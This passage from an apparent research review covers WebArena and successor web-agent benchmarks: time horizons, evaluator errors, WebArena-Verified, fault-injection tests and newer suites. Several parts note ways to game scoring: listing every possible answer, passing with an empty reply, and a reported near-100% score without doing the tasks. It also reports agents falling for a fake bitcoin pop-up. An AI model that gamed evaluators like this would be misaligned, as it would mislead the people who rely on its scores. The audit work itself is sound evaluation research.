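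A rival explanation is that models are good at taking in a lot of information but bad at acting coherently over a series of steps. Some early WebArena failures fit this well. For example, GPT-4 found the search box easily but kept retyping "DMV area" in it. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because an agent that could see clearly what its last action had changed would be less likely to repeat it.

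The ten-point gap between the two best interfaces that Kim and colleagues tested gives a rough idea of how much difference better tools can make. In the illustration, a gap of that size lengthens the horizon by about a third, while with the shallower slope of one-third it multiplies the horizon by about two and a half. METR found a gap of about fiftyfold, so tools of this kind seem to explain only a small part of it, at least for a mid-2026 model that already had a workable way to operate a page.

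Part of the gap may come from the benchmarks rather than the agents. A crude correction is to assume that no agent could complete the tasks the students failed, and so divide Operator's 58.1% success rate by the human rate of 78.24%. This gives Operator an adjusted success rate of 74% and a horizon of 229 seconds, which is still about 26 times shorter than the roughly 100 minutes that METR's comparison implies for other domains. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but bad scoring does not seem to explain all of it. Agents that could do many programming tasks of an hour or more were failing many two-minute tasks on websites.

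### What METR has published since

METR estimates that software horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. Over roughly the same period, the best WebArena score rose from CUGA's 61.7% to OpAgent's 71.6%, which implies horizon growth of about 1.4 times in the illustration, or 2.5 times with the shallower slope. Web skills may have improved more slowly than programming, but these figures are too weak to show that progress on the web slowed down. The strongest models often had no published WebArena score, and some of the remaining failures may be evaluator errors.

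METR's regular measurements still mainly use software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. For other domains, METR refers to the 2025 study, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

The software suite has since reached a ceiling too. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was this wide because the suite had too few long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. WebArena has the same problem, but at a few minutes rather than 16 hours.

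### WebArena in general reports on AI progress

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, does use WebArena, and reports the success rate directly without converting it into a horizon. Three of the benchmarks in its section on agents come with a human score:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Latest score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | about 15% (2023) | 74.3% (early 2026) | 78.2% | 4 points |
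| OSWorld | about 12% | 66.3% | about 72% | 6 points |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | about 20% (January 2025) | 74.5% (September 2025) | 92% | 17.5 points |

Stanford HAI describes the gap between AI and human scores on WebArena as the smallest among the agent benchmarks in the section, with the best "models" within 4 points of people. The 74.3% WebArena score matches that of WebTactix, a search system, whereas the AI Index credits the OSWorld figure to a single model, Claude Opus 4.5. The gaps on the two benchmarks therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and the two-point difference between them means little because the human scores come from small groups of students. The AI Index's headline chart of AI performance against human baselines uses OSWorld to represent computer use and omits WebArena.

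WebArena is a recent addition to Stanford HAI's AI Index. The agent section of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has headings for VisualAgentBench, RE-Bench and GAIA, but none for WebArena. VisualAgentBench is a different benchmark from VisualWebArena.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) measures progress without WebArena or VisualWebArena, and its section on current capabilities names neither. Its chart of leading systems' scores covers programming, mathematics and science questions. For agents, it relies on the length of the software tasks they can complete. They succeed 50% of the time on tasks lasting just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on 25-minute tasks. Its one point about web agents is that a pop-up advertisement can derail an entire task.

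In June 2026, Epoch AI had a page for OSWorld among its benchmark pages but none for either WebArena or VisualWebArena. Epoch AI also has a different way of getting a trend out of benchmarks that saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope for each benchmark. Difficulty takes the place of task length, so nobody has to time any humans. When models reach the top of an easy benchmark, harder ones carry the scale further up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They also found that capability predicted METR's software horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), and the conversion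 gives a doubling time of four to five months.

WebArena would fit awkwardly into this scheme. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks, while WebArena's records belong to combinations of models and harnesses that mostly have no scores elsewhere. The scheme also sums up each model in a single number. If METR is right that the same models have horizons tens of times shorter on websites than on software, that number would not show the difference a web benchmark is meant to measure.

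VisualWebArena's scores allow only a rough estimate of growth. If β is 1, the rise from GPT-4V's 16.37% to WebChallenger's 48.7% implies that the horizon tripled between January 2024 and June 2026, regardless of task length. The strongest models may well have improved faster.

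## Scoring errors, limits of realism and the repaired versions, 2025–2026

A published success rate counts the runs that the evaluator accepted, and the evaluator is sometimes wrong. When Oyamada and colleagues reviewed cotomi Act's runs by hand, they found false positives (failed tasks scored as completed) and false negatives (completed tasks scored as failed) on a "non-trivial fraction" of tasks. Other groups have tried to measure each kind of error, and the evidence is better for false negatives than for false positives.

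### Failed tasks that passed

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist and applied it to ten agent benchmarks. WebArena met 4 of 10 conditions on task design, 5 of 10 on scoring and 6 of 13 on how its paper reported results. It earned points for its fixed websites and for keeping the reference answers out of the agent's reach. It lost points because it had no procedure to guarantee that those answers were correct. It also lost points because the evaluator checks only the part of the site that a task concerns, so an agent that wrote the requested post and also deleted someone else's could still pass.

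Two scoring weaknesses let wrong answers pass. The must_include function ignores any text around the required answer, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. On unachievable tasks, the language model that grades free-form answers accepts an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing scores 4.4%.

The grading model can also misgrade answers to ordinary questions. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53, and the model marked this as correct. WebArena's creators had tested GPT-4 only on recognizing durations in different formats, which is easier than adding two travel times and noticing that the total is ten minutes short.

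It is unclear how often this happens. The introduction to the study by Zhu and colleagues gives an overestimate of 5.2% and attributes it to string matching. The results section gives a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attributes it to the grading model as well. If the figures are percentage points, they correspond to between 11 and 42 of the 812 tasks. The appendix describes the airport example, in which the grading model made the mistake, but doesn't explain how the 5.2% was calculated. The example proves that false positives occur, but the 5.2% is weak evidence of how often they do.

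In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could score nearly 100% on WebArena without doing the tasks. This is a good reason to inspect an agent's runs before trusting a high score, though it doesn't mean that any published record was achieved this way.

### Completed tasks that failed

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' verdicts on agents' runs with automatic ones. Across five benchmarks, including WebArena and VisualWebArena, rule-based scoring accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. At that rate even a flawless agent would score about 56% on WebArena, and several systems have passed 70%, so the rate must be higher for today's best systems. Their developers have probably learned what form of answer the evaluator accepts. Because the 55.9% figure pools all five benchmarks, it also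 doesn't measure how often BLIP-2, the small model that checks images for VisualWebArena, misjudges a photograph.

In a later audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks that is cheaper to run. They used four settings, all with a harness that kept a written memory of verified facts, progress and obstacles. Two settings added "Guide Text", which describes useful routes through the site and the fields to fill in, without giving the answer. After the original evaluator had scored each run, reviewers examined the failures.

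| Setting | Accepted by the evaluator | After human review | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 5.45 |
| Memory and Guide Text, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 7.27 |
| Memory, 25 steps | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 8.49 |
| Memory and Guide Text, 25 steps | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 7.27 |

The reviewers changed a verdict only if the state of the site, the screenshots or the agent's answer supported the change. The agent's claim that it had finished was not enough. In one run, for example, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers kept the failing verdict. They typically corrected verdicts when a right answer was in an unexpected format or when the final check had missed a change to the site.

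Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Some of the 43 to 51 accepted runs in each setting may have been false positives, which this review could not detect. The reviewers also forgave harmless extra text in an answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues treat the acceptance of irrelevant text as a flaw, so measured error rates depend partly on how strict the auditor is. If all the accepted runs were genuine, the evaluator recognized between 75% and 84% of the successes in each setting. This is much higher than 55.9%, but the remaining error is larger than the gap between many neighbouring systems on the leaderboard.

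The errors also distorted comparisons between settings. Without Guide Text, the agent's original score fell from 49 tasks to 43 when its step budget rose from 15 to 25, which made the extra steps look harmful. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. At 25 steps, the apparent benefit of Guide Text shrank from eight tasks to six. A six-task difference could easily be due to chance, since each agent attempted each task only once.

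Even the best corrected score, 38.18%, is about half of cotomi Act's 75.7% on the full benchmark. The harness is the most likely reason for the gap, which is much larger than the sampling error of about 7 points either way on 165 tasks. Of the 102 runs that still counted as failures in the best setting, 32 failed mainly because the agent kept scrolling up and down without learning anything new, 9 because it wrote actions in an invalid format, and 7 because it repeated exactly the same action. A better interface could prevent many of these failures, and the comparison by Kim and colleagues shows how much the interface alone can change a model's score.

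The step budget probably matters less. Some published systems had 100 steps or more, but going from 15 to 25 gained this agent almost nothing, and an agent stuck in a scrolling loop would waste the extra steps too. The choice of tasks may contribute, although *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on an agent with memory, describes WebArena-Lite as a quality-controlled selection, which should make high scores easier to get. The audit shows that quality control did not remove the false negatives. Half of the students' failures were slips, so the human score of 78% does not establish *WebATLAS*'s further claim that many of the original tasks are impossible.

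### WebArena-Verified

Some developers changed the scoring. In the evaluation of *Surfer 2* (2025), a computer-use agent, five copies of GPT-4.1 voted on the answers that needed a model's judgement, whereas WebArena's creators had used GPT-4. Two published WebArena scores may therefore differ partly because they came from different evaluators.

In December 2025, the business-software company ServiceNow released WebArena-Verified, intended as a common repaired version of the benchmark. ServiceNow had checked every task, reference answer and evaluator by hand. It kept all 812 tasks and the original sites but rewrote ambiguous instructions. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), Shuyan Zhou and Graham Neubig of the original WebArena team gave guidance and feedback.

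The repaired version requires each agent to end with a structured response, so an empty reply should no longer pass. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the agent states whether it retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page, and whether it succeeded. It also supplies any data the task asked for. If it could not do the task, it must choose a reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of the old catch-all "N/A".

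The evaluator then compares the data by type. One task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. If the agent writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", the evaluator converts them to full month names before comparing the months and counts with the reference. Dates, currencies, addresses and coordinates have their own conversions. These rules replace both must_include and the grading model, so the same response always gets the same verdict. They can also be stricter. An agent asked for information could sometimes pass the original benchmark by opening the right page without reporting anything, but it fails in WebArena-Verified.

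The paper *WebArena Verified* describes checking a site's stored data to score tasks that change the site. ServiceNow's documentation describes a different method, in which the evaluator reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the site. If the task is to open the user's to-do list, for example, the evaluator looks for a request for that page. Researchers can use saved logs to rescore old runs without restarting the websites, which makes it much easier to check someone else's result.

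This method can fail an agent that completes a task without sending the request the evaluator checks for. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that could create a forum post without sending that request, so the evaluator would not have detected the post. Baya's developers therefore combined WebArena-Verified's instructions with WebArena's original checks of answers and site content. WebArena's creators had objected to scoring agents against a reference sequence of actions because most tasks have several solutions, and checking for one expected request has the same problem to a lesser degree.

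The evidence for the repair is limited. *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives for the one baseline agent tested. Its abstract gives no matching figure for false positives and doesn't specify whether the 11% is a share of the false negatives or a number of percentage points. Gan and colleagues recovered an average of 7.1 points per setting. If the 11% is a share, removing that much of an error that size would raise a score by less than one point. The changes are sensible, but someone still needs to repeat the human review on WebArena-Verified to find out how many errors are left.

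Kim and colleagues could not reproduce 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they needed would not download. The 67.9% success rate of their WEB$HELL interface therefore covers 789 tasks. On all 812, it would be between 66.0% and 68.8%, depending on how many of the missing tasks the agent completed. The smaller "hard" selection has also grown from 137 tasks in the paper to 258 in the documentation, so a score on it is hard to interpret unless the developer names the version.

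### What frozen copies leave out

WebArena-Verified corrects the measurement but keeps the same few websites, unchanged. In WebArena the agent starts logged in, the sites' layouts never change, and nobody tries to trick the agent. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested one of these simplifications by making the websites less reliable. Their tool intercepts traffic between the agent and the site and can delay a page or replace it with an error message, without modifying the benchmark or the agent.

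Kara and colleagues ran SteP, an early record-holder, with GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps on 660 WebArena tasks, excluding map tasks. They simulated network errors with a ten-second delay followed by an error page, and server errors by returning the standard internal-error code. A person would usually reload the page after either error, so the researchers also tried a prompt that advised the agent to do the same.

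| Condition | Success rate | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 12.6 |
| Network error | 3.7% | 3.2 |
| Network error, with advice to reload | 7.1% | 6.4 |
| Server error | 5.3% | 3.0 |
| Server error, with advice to reload | 9.0% | 7.8 |

Network errors cut the agent's successes by 70% and server errors by 57%, because the agent mostly gave up after about three actions. After a network error, it tended to report immediately that the task was unachievable. That is the correct response to WebArena's unachievable tasks, so some of the two dozen tasks it still passed may have been of that kind.

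These drops probably exaggerate the problem for current agents. SteP had scored 33.5% with GPT-4 Turbo, so the 12.4% starting point was low even by 2024 standards. Advice to reload also helped far more on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. Network errors there cut a different agent's success rate from 42% to 2%, and the advice brought it back to 41%. Kara and colleagues later trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery from such failures, which raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. The weakness looks fixable, but an ordinary WebArena score doesn't show whether a developer has fixed it.

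Deliberate deception may be harder for agents to handle. On REAL, a benchmark of imitation commercial sites, Kara and colleagues showed agents a pop-up that offered free bitcoin. The GPT-4o agent clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks, and some agents then tried to continue the original task on the fake site it opened. WebArena's standard tasks contain no such traps, so an agent can do well on them and still be unsafe to use with a real account.

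VisualWebArena has similar limits. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a critique of computer-use benchmarks, credits it with realistic sites that researchers can reset exactly. But VisualWebArena has no automated check that its tasks are feasible, non-trivial and up to date. Tasks made from the same template also share page design and data, so success on many of them is weak evidence that an agent could handle an unfamiliar shop.

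The original argument for testing on copies of websites has nonetheless held up well. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section of OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, so an unchanged agent's score there could fall by up to 28 points. Kim and colleagues had to drop questions from WebWalkerQA, which also uses live sites, because the pages no longer contained the evidence for the answer. They lost 23 WebArena tasks to a failed download, but the remaining tasks still ran on the same content. Copies also let an agent place orders and delete posts without hurting anyone. These are large advantages for comparing agents over several years, and live tests would be useful alongside copies but would replace them poorly.

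### Larger successors

*WebArena-Pro* keeps the copies but uses many more of them. It has 300 tasks on 20 applications, including imitations of Slack, Figma, Spotify and Airbnb, and every task has its own template. Some tasks require listening to audio or watching video. The sites return to their starting state before each task, which prevents the carry-over between tasks that WebArena allows. (Gan and colleagues suspected such carry-over in at least one of their runs.)

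An earlier version of *WebArena-Pro* reported a best score of 37.0%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November 2026 the best score had risen to 62.3%, only partly because of newer models. In the November results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% in a generic web-agent harness and 48.0% in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, though it also handled audio and video differently in the two.

Current agents still struggle with tasks that span several sites or depend on audio. GPT 6.1 Sol completed 67.2% of single-site tasks but 52.1% of those that span several sites. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 18 of the 23 tasks that depend on the content of a video, but only 3 of the 20 that depend on the content of an audio recording. These rates are not comparable with WebArena's, partly because this benchmark's creators discarded any candidate task that a test agent solved on its first attempt.

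*WebArena-Pro* takes the opposite approach to scoring from WebArena-Verified. Each task has a human-written list of criteria, and an agent must meet all of them. Fixed rules check criteria with one unambiguous result, such as an exact name, and a language model judges the rest. The model can also accept work that the fixed rules rejected, but it cannot overturn a pass. This should give credit to many correct but unexpected solutions. However, where a rule has already given a verdict, the model's mistakes can only add false positives, so its accuracy is important. *WebArena-Pro* reports that its judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, agrees with human reviewers nearly as well as more expensive models do.

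Writing 300 tasks by hand is slow, and WebArena's lead author has tried to automate the work. In *WebArena-Infinity*, Zhou (2026) used a team of coding and browsing agents to build websites and checkable tasks from material such as user manuals. The first release had 10 sites and 1,260 tasks. Agents succeeded noticeably less often on these tasks than on hand-built benchmarks. Zhou may be right that this is a sign of suitable complexity, but broken tasks and faulty evaluators would also lower the scores. A human review of the failures, like the one on WebArena-Lite, would help to distinguish these explanations.
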